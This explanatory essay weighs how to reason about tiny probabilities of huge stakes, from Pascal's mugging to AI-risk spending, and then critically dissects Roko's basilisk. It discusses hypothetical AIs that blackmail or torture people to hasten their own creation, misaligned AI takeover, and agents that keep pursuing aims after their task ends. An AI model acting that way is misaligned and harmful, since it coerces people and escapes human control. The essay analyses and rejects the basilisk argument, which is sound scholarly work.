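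Another suggestion came from the economist Robin Hanson, who commented on Yudkowsky's post that the number of people a stranger claims to be able to hurt should have little connection with the number the stranger can really hurt. Others developed this into a penalty on large claims. If the lives of N people depend on one person's decision, very few of those people can be in the position to decide, so the chance that any given person is in it should be roughly 1 in N. The expected number of lives at stake is then N times 1/N, or about one, however large N is.

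Bostrom's Pascal starts to reason this way, as Baumann (2009) points out in *Counting on numbers*. Early in the dialogue, he considers a promise of 20,000 livres much less credible than a promise of 100, and the mugger doesn't object. If Pascal had kept reasoning this way, he would have noticed that the mugger's offer of 1,000 quadrillion days was a hundred times larger than one that was merely fair. If he had then judged the larger offer a hundred times less probable, the deal would have been no better than fair.

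Yudkowsky objected in 2013 that this response can make a true claim impossible to believe. An astronomer who is the first to see an asteroid heading for Earth may start with a 1 in 8 billion chance of being the person everyone depends on, but a few nights of good photographs can overcome those odds. If 3↑↑↑↑3 people depended on the observer, no photographs could, because it would always be more probable that the observer was hallucinating.

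Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed giving less weight to poorly grounded estimates in *Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally* (2011). His method combines an estimate with what a person would expect before seeing it. When both follow a bell curve, the result is an average in which each counts in proportion to its precision:

$$\text{adjusted value} = \frac{m/s^2 + e/t^2}{1/s^2 + 1/t^2}$$

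Here *m* is the value the person expected beforehand, and *s* is the typical spread around it. The new estimate is *e*, and its typical error is *t*. In an invented example, most projects are worth about 1 unit, with a spread of 1. A careful estimate of 10, with an error of 1, raises the expected value of a project from 1 to 5.5. A rough estimate of 10, with an error of 10, raises it only to about 1.09. An estimate of 1,000, with an error of 1,000, raises it only to about 1.001, so the largest estimate has the least effect.

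This explains why a mugger's arithmetic shouldn't persuade people, but the explanation depends heavily on the bell curve. With a spread of 1, a project worth 1,000 units is practically impossible under that curve before anybody has looked at it. Some projects, such as eradicating smallpox, were far better than average. If a person's starting assumptions allow for such rare cases, the adjustment is weaker and the mugger's argument may become somewhat persuasive again.

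The research organisation Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* makes a related case for treating some small probabilities as zero because the evidence is too coarse to determine them. Unlike a fixed threshold, this approach would not round down a lottery ticket's one-in-50-million chance of winning, which can be calculated from the number of tickets. But if the evidence is too coarse to distinguish one in a trillion from zero, it may also be too coarse to distinguish one in a trillion from one in a million, and someone who rounds down is assuming that the true figure is at the low end.

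The last response is to accept the conclusion. In philosophy, fanaticism is the view that a tiny probability of a large enough benefit is better than a guaranteed modest one. Harris, in *Summary*, gives the example of someone with £1,500 to donate. The money will probably save a life if it is spent on mosquito nets. It will almost certainly achieve nothing if it is spent on computer simulations of brains, because the project may well be physically impossible, but success could allow worthwhile lives to continue far into the future. A fanatic would fund the simulations if the possible benefit were large enough.

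*In defence of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) argues that rejecting fanaticism is worse than accepting it. People who reject it have to turn down attractive trade-offs. They also have to either rank similar gambles inconsistently or let absurdly small differences in probability determine their ranking, and they may refuse to rank two options the way they know they would if they learned more. Their choices can even depend on events in ancient Egypt. For instance, if extra happy lives count for less when there have already been many, a donor choosing a charity would need to know how many happy Egyptians there were.

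Wilkinson's position still implies that we should let someone die of malaria for the sake of a project that will almost certainly fail, and do so again the next time somebody promises more. But it doesn't require paying the mugger. A fanatic who agrees with Hanson can refuse because the probability that the mugger will deliver falls in proportion to the size of the promise.

Every theory of how to weigh tiny probabilities seems to have implausible consequences. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that any such theory has to be reckless, timid or non-transitive. Suppose someone is certain to live one more happy year, and can repeatedly swap what they have for ten times as many years at 99% of the current probability. Every swap looks like a good deal, but after 2,000 of them the chance of getting any years at all is about 1 in 540 million.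 A reckless person keeps swapping and will almost certainly die at once. A timid person refuses at some point, and so turns down any reward, however large, to avoid a slight drop in probability. A person with non-transitive preferences approves of every swap but still prefers the certain year to the final gamble, so their preferences are circular.

### When AI risk is a mugging

Pascal's mugger offers no evidence for his powers except his word, and his argument works just as well if his listener finds him a thousand times less credible. Most arguments about AI risk aren't like this. Carlsmith's estimate was 5%, and the tournament's median superforecaster put the chance of extinction by AI at 0.38%. These figures may be badly wrong, but they are trillions of times higher than the probabilities in Pascal's mugging. Yudkowsky himself has said that people worried about existential risk shouldn't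 argue from tiny probabilities of large impacts.

The chance that one person's action will prevent a catastrophe is much smaller than the chance of the catastrophe itself. Thorstad quotes the philosophers Hilary Greaves and Will MacAskill as suggesting that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending has at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting an existential catastrophe from AI. A donor who gives $1,000 provides a millionth of that sum, and so has about a 1 in 100 billion chance of making the difference. The EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* gives the reply that such work is no more Pascalian than voting, since voters together always decide an election even though a single vote hardly ever does. On this reply, people should judge what a million donors achieve together, and then ask whether the 1 in 100,000 figure has any support.

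Greaves and MacAskill also point out that nobody calls it fanatical to wear a seat belt, although driving 500 miles carries only about a one in a million risk of death. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* accepts this but denies that it justifies making any sacrifice, however large, for a one in a million chance of something enormous. Wearing a seat belt takes almost no effort, and the risk it protects against adds up over a lifetime of driving, to about 1 in 1,000 for someone who drives 500,000 miles.

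Some arguments about the future do resemble the mugging. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (Balfour 2021), a stranger in a pub asks for a pint and claims that buying it has an infinitesimal probability of affecting the future of humanity. Thorstad quotes a blogger, Bentham's Bulldog, who starts from an estimate that the future could contain 10⁵² happy people. If that estimate has a 0.01% chance of being right, then reducing the risk of extinction by 1 in 10²⁰ creates 10²⁸ lives in expectation. Nobody could detect a reduction that small, and the expected gain would still be 10¹⁹ lives if the blogger's probability were a billion times too high.

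Readers can test an argument about AI by dividing its main probability by a thousand. If the recommendation stays the same because the imagined future is so vast, evidence about AI has almost no bearing on it. If someone recommends spending on safety because a 2% risk of eight billion deaths is intolerable, lowering the estimate to 0.002% would, and should, make the case much weaker.

### Who has to justify a 1% estimate

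Thorstad's dispute with Richard Chappell began over longtermism, the view that improving the distant future is among the most important things people can do. Thorstad had argued in an earlier paper that people who think the risk of extinction is high should see less value in reducing it, unless they expect the danger to pass.

Suppose the risk of extinction is 20% in every century. Humanity can then expect to survive four more centuries, and making this century perfectly safe only raises that to five, because later centuries are just as dangerous. To argue that the benefit is huge, longtermists need to assume that the risk is high now but will soon fall very low and stay there, which Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis. He thought this hypothesis was probably false and the arguments for it were inconclusive.

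Chappell (2025), in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, replied that the hypothesis doesn't have to be probable. If, to use invented numbers, humanity would survive for 100,000 centuries after getting through this one, removing a 20% risk now would gain 20,000 centuries in expectation. Someone who gives this hypothesis a probability of only 1%, and constant risk 99%, should still expect to gain about 201 centuries, 200 of them from the hypothesis they think is almost certainly false. "Even just a 1% chance of extremely high stakes" is enough, he writes, unless an equally large possible harm cancels it out.

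Thorstad describes a "nontrivial probability gambit," in which someone gives a doubtful claim a modest-sounding probability instead of defending it, then argues from the size of the stakes. He responds with an invented scenario, the "time of carols," in which all future people spend their lives tied up while Christmas carols play endlessly. People can invent such claims without limit. Most of them exclude one another, so they can't all have a probability of 1%, and Thorstad would happily give the carols scenario less than 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

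The time of perils is less silly, but he points out that longtermists need a version in which the risk is perhaps 10–20% this century, falls by a factor of 10,000 or 100,000 within a few centuries, and then stays low without exception for a million or a billion years. He doesn't think it's obvious that the probability of all this is near 1%, or even near 10⁻¹⁵. He also warns that repeating the gambit shrinks the combined probability. Eight claims at 1% each, with each estimate assuming the earlier claims are true, have a combined probability of 10⁻¹⁶, which is below Monton's threshold.

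In a comment under Thorstad's essay, Chappell said that this misread him. He meant his numbers as illustrations for readers who already found the hypothesis somewhat credible, and his point was about how expected value works. In his essay, he allows people to give a claim a vanishingly small probability if they sincerely think it deserves one, and says he would dismiss a Pascalian mugger this way.

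Chappell is right that a claim can be probably false and still dominate the calculation, so calling the arguments for it inconclusive doesn't settle the matter. Thorstad is right that 1% isn't a neutral starting point. But 10⁻¹⁵ isn't neutral either, and anyone who proposes it is claiming to know a great deal about the next million years. A reader of Chappell's essay worked out something that makes the smaller figure harder to defend. The reader first objected that a very long future requires absurd confidence about each century in it, then withdrew the objection after seeing that the risk only has to fall gradually. If the risk in the Nth century from now is 1 in N, starting with the second, the chance of surviving 1,000 centuries is:

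$$\frac{1}{2} \times \frac{2}{3} \times \frac{3}{4} \times \dots \times \frac{999}{1000} = \frac{1}{1000}$$

None of these yearly or per-century risks has to be zero, and Laplace's rule assigns nearly the same risks to a species that keeps surviving. A long future could therefore have a probability far above 10⁻¹⁵ without requiring an extremely unlikely event, though this doesn't establish the time of perils hypothesis.

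Both sides therefore need to justify their number. A 1% estimate for an AI catastrophe this century is better supported than an estimate for the time of perils, because people have at least broken it into steps, argued over each step and compared it with what AI systems do. The risk would also matter even without a vast future at stake, since a 1% chance of killing eight billion people is an expected loss of 80 million lives.

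### A worked decision

All the numbers in this example are invented. A government thinks a certain AI disaster has a 2% probability and would cost 1,000 units. A safety measure would halve the risk and cost 30 units. Its expected benefit is:

$$0.02 \times 0.5 \times 1{,}000 = 10$$

The measure costs three times what it is expected to save, so on these numbers the government shouldn't adopt it, even while taking the danger seriously. The measure would break even at a probability of 6%, since 0.06 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 30.

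Suppose researchers can run a test that comes out positive 50% of the time when the disaster is coming and 5% of the time when it isn't. A positive result has a likelihood ratio of 10 and raises the probability from 2% to about 17%. The measure's expected benefit is then about 85, well above its cost. A negative result lowers the probability to about 1%, and the government does nothing.

The value of information is how much better people can expect to do by learning something before they decide. The test comes out positive 5.9% of the time (1% from real dangers and 4.9% from false alarms). In those cases, the government gains about 55 units on average by adopting the measure (a benefit of 85 minus a cost of 30). The test is therefore worth up to 0.059 × 55, or about 3.2 units. A government that rejects the measure at a cost of 30 units should still be willing to pay 2 units for the test.

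A test is worth nothing if no result would change the decision. If the measure cost 100 units instead of 30, even a positive result wouldn't justify it. Delay can also remove most of a test's value. If waiting for the result meant that the measure would cut the risk by only a quarter, the test would be worth about 0.7 units. This loss of value is the best argument for acting on AI before the evidence is in, but anyone who makes it has to show how much harder the measure becomes with time.

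Uncertainty about the 2% doesn't change the expected benefit of acting now. Suppose the government thinks there is a 90% chance that the risk is zero and a 10% chance that it is 20%. The average is still 2%, and the measure is still worth 10. But finding out which is true would now be worth 7 units, because there is a 10% chance that the government would learn the measure is worth 100 and adopt it for 30, a net gain of 70. Uncertainty about the risk from AI is therefore a reason to pay for research, but it doesn't justify relaxing or panicking.

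### Ignoring, monitoring, studying and restricting

With the original numbers and a test that costs 1 unit, the government should do nothing if the disaster's probability is below about 1%. Between about 1% and 10% it should run the test first, and above 10% it should adopt the measure without waiting. Nobody can say exactly where AI risk falls on such a scale, but the same order of responses applies as the probability rises.

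Someone can reasonably ignore a scenario if it has no known mechanism, or if nothing anyone could learn or do would make a difference, but not just because it doesn't sound serious. Both reasons apply to the scenario in which stray radiation turns a spam filter into a military strategist.

Monitoring requires a sign that would appear early enough to be useful, and somebody whose job is to look for it. One such sign would be an agent continuing to pursue an aim after its task has ended. It also helps to decide beforehand what would trigger a stronger response, because people who wait to see how worried they feel can get used to the warning signs.

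Studying a scenario takes more effort, and is justified only if the answer could change a decision. A tenth staged experiment in which a model misbehaves under pressure may not meet that standard. An experiment that also gave the model a harmless way to succeed would be more likely to meet it.

Restrictions require the most justification. Their supporters need to show that the measure would lower the risk rather than move the same work to another country, and that the reduction is worth what people would lose. They should also give the public reasons that others can check. A reversible rule needs less evidence than an irreversible one. It is reasonable to support mandatory incident reports even at a probability far too low to justify a ban.

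The Distraction Argument is a poor reason to disbelieve a scenario, but a fairer objection to spending money, talent and political effort on it instead of on harms that AI already causes. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. They describe critics who want more attention for the power of large technology companies, society's dependence on privately owned infrastructure, and the use of AI to police vulnerable groups. One of their examples is SB 1047, a Californian bill, vetoed by the governor, that would have required safety tests and made companies liable for catastrophic harm from models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist".

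Price answers that people can care about both kinds of risk, and that today's decisions may limit tomorrow's options. That's true, but he also accepts that money and time are finite. The worked decision can therefore count the best alternative use of the money as part of the cost. If 30 units spent on present harms would do 40 units of good, the safety measure has to do more than 40 units of good. The same comparison applies to a programme against present harms, which isn't automatically the better choice just because its victims already exist.

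The objection is stronger against some responses than others. Having a few researchers monitor AI agents takes very little away from other work, and rules such as independent audits can help with both present and future harms. The objection is stronger against a major law, because legislators can pass only a few in a session. Bareis and colleagues would rather legislators focused on how companies and governments are building AI into society now, since any later catastrophe would have to grow out of those arrangements. Someone who fears an AI takeover can agree with much of this, because they also need to know which systems AI agents can reach now and who can cut them off.

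## Roko's basilisk assessed from start to finish

Roko's basilisk began as an argument about charity. On 22 July 2010, Roko, then a prolific writer on LessWrong, posted *Public Choice and the Altruist's Burden*, about the social penalties people face for giving away too much money. The next day he posted a follow-up, *Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick*. LessWrong deleted it, but its main paragraph survives in RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk*, which is hostile to LessWrong, and in Alignment Forum's *Roko's basilisk*, which gives LessWrong's side.

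Roko imagined a superintelligent AI that wants what is best for humanity. About 150,000 people die every day, so such an AI would want to exist as early as possible. It might therefore have committed itself to punishing everyone who knew about existential risks and didn't give all their disposable income to reducing them. People who foresaw this would give more, and the AI would arrive sooner. Roko called this unjust but "oh-so-very utilitarian". He also suggested that people could escape punishment cheaply by buying a lottery ticket and promising the winnings to AI research. If every possible outcome happens in some parallel world, a version of the buyer wins and donates the money.

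Retellings often leave out Roko's conclusion. The Conversation's *Elon Musk, Grimes, and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together* presents a choice between helping an all-powerful AI and risking eternal punishment. But as Alignment Forum explains, Roko was arguing that nobody should build the kind of AI Yudkowsky had proposed, because it would turn against the people it was supposed to serve.

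### The ban and the frightened readers

Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, called Roko an idiot. He wrote that superintelligences could have a motive to blackmail only people who thought about them in enough detail. According to RationalWiki, he deleted Roko's post within four hours. He also banned the topic, and the ban lasted until October 2015.

In later comments on Reddit, Yudkowsky said he had "very foolishly yelled" at Roko and had never believed that Roko's version would work. He said he had feared that some unknown variant might, and that its probability didn't matter because nobody could gain anything from reading about it. His 2010 comment partly supports this account. In it, he already gave the argument for ignoring blackmail and doubted that anyone knew enough to be in danger. But he also warned that the post might give superintelligences a stronger motive to do evil things, so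 he took the general danger seriously.

The ban made the idea famous. In 2014, Slate called it "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time" and said that at least some LessWrong members believed it. Alignment Forum objects that reports like this cite only the ban as evidence. In *Todays xkcd*, a LessWrong discussion of a popular webcomic that mentioned the basilisk, several users blamed Yudkowsky's reaction for the publicity.

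Some readers were distressed. Roko wrote that one person at Yudkowsky's institute had already had terrible nightmares about the idea, and RationalWiki reports that its editors received emails from LessWrong readers asking for help. In a 2016 survey of LessWrong's wider readership, 331 of 1,606 people said they had felt some anxiety about the basilisk, though more than half of them added that they worry about everything. Of the 804 who said how long their longest spell of worry lasted, 711 said an hour or less and four said years. About 5% of those asked thought the argument was correct. The respondents were volunteers, so these figures are rough, but they suggest that few readers felt lasting fear or believed the argument.

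Critics still use the basilisk against people who worry about AI. The blog post *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference* (2026) calls it an "unhinged" belief from the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky rejected the argument on the day it appeared, and the case for expecting an AI takeover doesn't use any of the basilisk's unusual premises.

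### The premises

Written out as an argument, the popular version has six premises:

1. Someone builds a superintelligence.
2. It cares about having been built sooner.
3. It can identify or recreate people who knew it might exist and didn't help.
4. It gains by punishing them, although the past is fixed.
5. People alive now can predict it well enough for the threat to work.
6. No other possible agent has the opposite incentive.

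Therefore, anyone who has heard of the AI should help to build it.

The first three claims are forecasts. The fourth and fifth are partly about how a rational agent would decide. They are the most original part of the argument, and the part where a feeling of insight can most easily be mistaken for proof. The sixth is false as stated, since anyone can describe an agent with the opposite incentive, but the argument needs only the weaker claim that such agents don't cancel out the threat.

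### How a threat can come from someone who doesn't exist

People often respond to someone who doesn't exist yet. A prison guard under a dictatorship may treat prisoners better because he expects a future court to put guards on trial. The guard is acting on what he expects now, so the court doesn't have to affect the past. His expectation is reasonable because the court will have its own reasons to punish him, such as deterring later guards.

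Once the basilisk exists, punishing people would use up resources and could not make it have existed earlier. Causal decision theory tells an agent to choose the action that will cause the best results, so an AI that followed it would punish no one. People who knew this would have no reason to fear punishment.

Roko's argument therefore depends on a different theory of rational choice. The prisoner's dilemma shows why anyone would want one. Two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect. They get $10 each if both cooperate and $1 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets $15 and the other gets nothing. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does, so causal decision theory recommends it.

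But if the other player is an exact copy, both will make the same choice, so the only possible results are $10 each or $1 each. Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory recommends cooperating here, even though neither copy causes the other's choice. The match doesn't have to be perfect. If the other player makes the same choice with probability *p*, cooperating pays 10*p* on average and defecting pays *p* + 15(1 − *p*), so cooperating is better whenever *p* is above 62.5%.

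Caspar Oesterheld also uses this kind of reasoning to argue that civilisations in distant parts of the universe could cooperate without ever making contact. If they reason alike, a civilisation that considers the others' values makes it more likely that they will consider its own. So it isn't enough to object that the basilisk and its victims can never talk to each other.

Alignment Forum extends the idea across time with two characters, Alice and Bob. Alice lives first, but she knows exactly what program Bob will run. The program does things she likes if she left Bob a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she didn't. Knowing this, she leaves the money. If the program didn't carry out threats once the past was fixed, she would know that too and keep her money. Bob therefore gains from being an agent that carries out threats, even though actually carrying one out wouldn't benefit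 him.

### The first three premises

Readers can use the general debate about AI to estimate how likely the first premise is. The second is plausible, since almost any goal is easier to achieve with an earlier start. But Roko's AI cares about people, so it would have to count torturing them as a harm. Yudkowsky said that if he had expected a design to torture people, he would have built a different AI. A defender can answer that designers make mistakes, and that an AI with less kind goals would also have reason to prefer an earlier start.

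The third premise looks hard to satisfy because most versions of the story have the AI recreate dead people as simulations. RationalWiki objects that the necessary data would no longer exist, and that the threat is pointless unless people regard a copy's suffering as their own, which philosophers dispute. These are good objections for people who die before the AI arrives, but not for anyone still alive, because the AI could look up what that person had written and donated.

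The basilisk would also have trouble deciding whom to blame. The novelist Charles Stross points out that if AI systems improve themselves over many generations, people today will have contributed only very indirectly to the final one. He compares punishing them to punishing Hitler's great-great-grandmother.

### Why the punishment gains nothing

Bob's threat works because Alice's choice depends on what Bob will really do. The same condition can be written for the basilisk. Let *h*₁ be the chance that a person helps if the AI will really punish those who don't, and *h*₀ the chance that the person helps if it won't. If the help is worth *B* to the AI and punishing one person costs it *C*, its average gain per person from a policy of punishing is:

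$$(h_1 - h_0)\,B - (1 - h_1)\,C$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *B* is 1,000 and *C* is 1. Alice can read the program, so she might help 90% of the time if the threat is real and 10% if it isn't. The policy then gains about 800. People today can't read the program of an AI that nobody has designed. If 10% of them would help whether or not the AI will punish anyone, the first term is zero and the policy loses 0.9.

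Even if fear of the basilisk persuades many people to help, it gives the AI no reason to punish anyone. Suppose half of people help, but would have been just as afraid of an AI that was never going to punish anyone. The AI gets their help either way, and loses 0.5 by punishing the others. Yudkowsky made this point in 2014, when he said that a blackmailing AI would much prefer people to believe in the threat without having to carry it out.

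A defender can reply that even a very weak link between the threat and people's choices could be enough. With these numbers, the policy would be worthwhile if a real threat raised the chance of helping from 10% to just 10.1%. People also wouldn't need to read the machine's program. If punishing were the rational policy for any superintelligence, careful people might work that out, just as they can prove a theorem that a future machine will also prove. Their beliefs would then depend on what such a machine actually does.

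This is the best defence of the basilisk, but it requires a lot of human reasoning. Nobody has finished the decision theories involved, and Yudkowsky wrote that "literally nobody on Earth, including me" had the knowledge needed to be blackmailed in this way, even on purpose. A person who only imagines a threatening AI has learned nothing about the real one, because they would have imagined the same thing if the real AI were going to be harmless. The effect could also go the other way. Roko took the threat as a reason not to build the AI, so if everyone reacted like him, *h*₁ would be lower than *h*₀ and punishing would leave the AI even worse off.

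### Why ignoring the threat works

Even if people could foresee exactly what the AI would do, someone who never gives in to such threats would help no more often when the threat was real. For that person *h*₁ equals *h*₀, so the AI can only lose by punishing them. Yudkowsky's first angry comment recommended this policy of accepting exchanges that benefit both sides and ignoring all blackmail.

RationalWiki adds that the threat fails whether or not the AI can simulate a person accurately. If it can, it will see that the person refuses and that threats are useless. If it can't, whatever it punishes isn't that person. The second argument doesn't apply to people who are still alive, since the AI could punish them without simulating them. But it would still have no reason to, because it would know from the record that they hadn't helped.

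A person can ignore a threat and still think about it. Someone who lies awake worrying about the basilisk but doesn't donate has refused its demand as completely as someone who laughs at it.

One reply is that the blackmailer could commit first to punishing people even if they were certain to refuse, so that everyone would have to give in or suffer. Yudkowsky answers a similar worry with a game in which one player proposes how to split $10 and both get nothing if the other rejects the offer. Suppose the other player demands $6 and will reject anything less. Yudkowsky would offer the $6 slightly less than five times in six. The other player would then get slightly less than $5 on average, which is worse than accepting an even split. Committing early to a stubborn demand therefore gains nothing against someone who responds this way.

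The basilisk is in an even weaker position, because people, not the basilisk, made up the threat. By the time it exists, they will already have either helped build it or not.

According to the Alignment Forum, theorists haven't proved that a rational agent can resist every kind of blackmail. People also often give in to ordinary blackmail. But an ordinary blackmailer can show the victim compromising photographs, and the victim can check whether earlier threats were carried out. Someone who hears about the basilisk has no such evidence that the threat is real.

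### Rival AIs

Yudkowsky pointed out in the original discussion that one can just as easily imagine an AI with the opposite demand. In the hidden caption of a 2014 xkcd strip, which explain xkcd's *1450* reproduces, the cartoonist claims to be working on an AI that will eternally torment everyone who failed to make fun of the basilisk's believers. RationalWiki gives the example of the computer in Harlan Ellison's story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream". That computer hates humanity for having created it, so helping to build it would be a bad way to avoid torture.

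This is the old "many gods" objection to Pascal's wager, that another god might punish people for believing in the first one. If one AI would punish those who don't help, with probability *p*, and another would punish those who do, with probability *r*, helping is worthwhile only if:

$$(p - r) \times \text{harm of the punishment} > \text{cost of helping}$$

If *p* and *r* are equal, the left side is zero, however terrible the punishment.

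A defender can object that the probabilities aren't equal. An AI that wants to have existed sooner has an understandable motive, while one that torments people for not making jokes is silly. If *p* is even slightly higher and the punishment is eternal, helping is the better choice. But other possible AIs have understandable motives too. A benevolent AI might want to discourage people from giving in to blackmail, and one company's AI might object to people who had helped a competitor's. The basilisk might even suspect that a stronger AI is simulating it to check how it treats people.

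We can't show that these possibilities cancel exactly, and treating them as equal because we know so little would repeat the mistake of counting an AI's possible goals. The objection shows only that nobody has a good reason to think *p* is higher than *r*. It is therefore weaker than the objections about prediction and refusal, which don't depend on comparing the probabilities of imaginary machines. It still persuaded Roko, who in 2020 compared his basilisk to Pascal's wager and said it had the same flaw.

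### Putting numbers on the premises

The estimates in this table are invented, and each assumes that the premises above it are true. The fourth covers only whether the AI would be willing to carry out a threat that would use up resources, if having that policy had brought it more help. The fifth covers whether people's choices depend on what the AI will do.

| Premise | Estimate | Product so far |
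|---|---|---|
| 1. Someone builds a superintelligence | 50% | 50% |
| 2. It cares about having been built sooner | 50% | 25% |
| 3. It can identify or recreate those who didn't help | 50% | 12.5% |
| 4. It would carry out a costly threat after the fact | 10% | 1.25% |
| 5. People can predict it, and give in, well enough for the threat to work | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 800,000 |
| 6. Rival agents don't cancel the threat | 10% | 1 in 8 million |

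The result is the chance that the threat gives someone a good reason to help. It depends most on the fifth premise. Making the first three premises certain would raise the result only to 1 in a million, but making the fifth certain would raise it to 1 in 800. Roko wrote in December 2010 of "1/500 type numbers", and on these estimates nobody could get close to that without being nearly sure of the fifth premise.

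The multiple-stage fallacy is less of a worry here, because the fifth estimate has a specific reason behind it. But if there is a 1% chance that this reason is mistaken, and the premise would have a 10% chance of being true in that case, the fifth estimate rises to about 0.11% and the total to about 1 in 730,000. Multiplying that total by an eternity of torture would bring back Pascal's mugging. However, an unknown mistake in decision theory could also make a rival's threat work, so allowing for such a mistake gives no more reason to help than to refuse.

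RationalWiki also lists the many conditions that the basilisk needs and concludes that the more convincing a story is, the less likely it is. That goes too far, since good evidence can also make a story convincing. The basilisk is weak because one of its conditions has almost nothing to support it.

### What could be observed, and what to do

Progress in AI bears on the first premise, and better records of people's lives bear on the third. Researchers could test part of the fourth by having AI models play games in which carrying out a threat leaves them worse off and can no longer influence the other player's choices. If models often carried out such threats, designers should worry, though this wouldn't show what a superintelligence would do. The fifth premise would become more probable if people learned to predict in detail how an AI would behave before anyone had built it. Readers' fear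 is not evidence that the story is true, because it would frighten people just as much if it were false.

The basilisk gives nobody a reason to donate money, change career or help build an AI. It does give some support to Roko's own recommendation that designers not build systems that use threats of this kind. That advice is easy to follow and sensible even if the rest of the argument fails, because an AI that blackmails people would be dangerous for ordinary reasons.

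The ban is only one case, but it suggests that suppressing a frightening idea can also suppress its refutations. Yudkowsky saw possible harm in discussion and no benefit. But the deleted comments contained many of the best refutations, and the people who most needed them had already heard the argument. For someone who accepts the refutations and is still anxious, RationalWiki sensibly recommends a therapist, since more decision theory is unlikely to help.

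The basilisk also has much less support than the two scenarios that people often mention alongside it:

| | What it shows | Weakest premise | Whether its steps can be tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclip maximiser | Great intelligence doesn't guarantee decent goals | As a forecast, that someone builds a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible | Partly: researchers can study which goals training produces |
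| Takeover scenario | How misaligned AI systems could gain lasting power | That people permanently fail to regain control | The early steps can, and some evidence exists; the last can't be tested safely |
| Roko's basilisk | Threatening people can pay only if their choices depend on whether the threat is real | That people's choices now depend on what a future AI will really do | Hardly: experiments can study how AI models use threats, but not what an undesigned AI will do |
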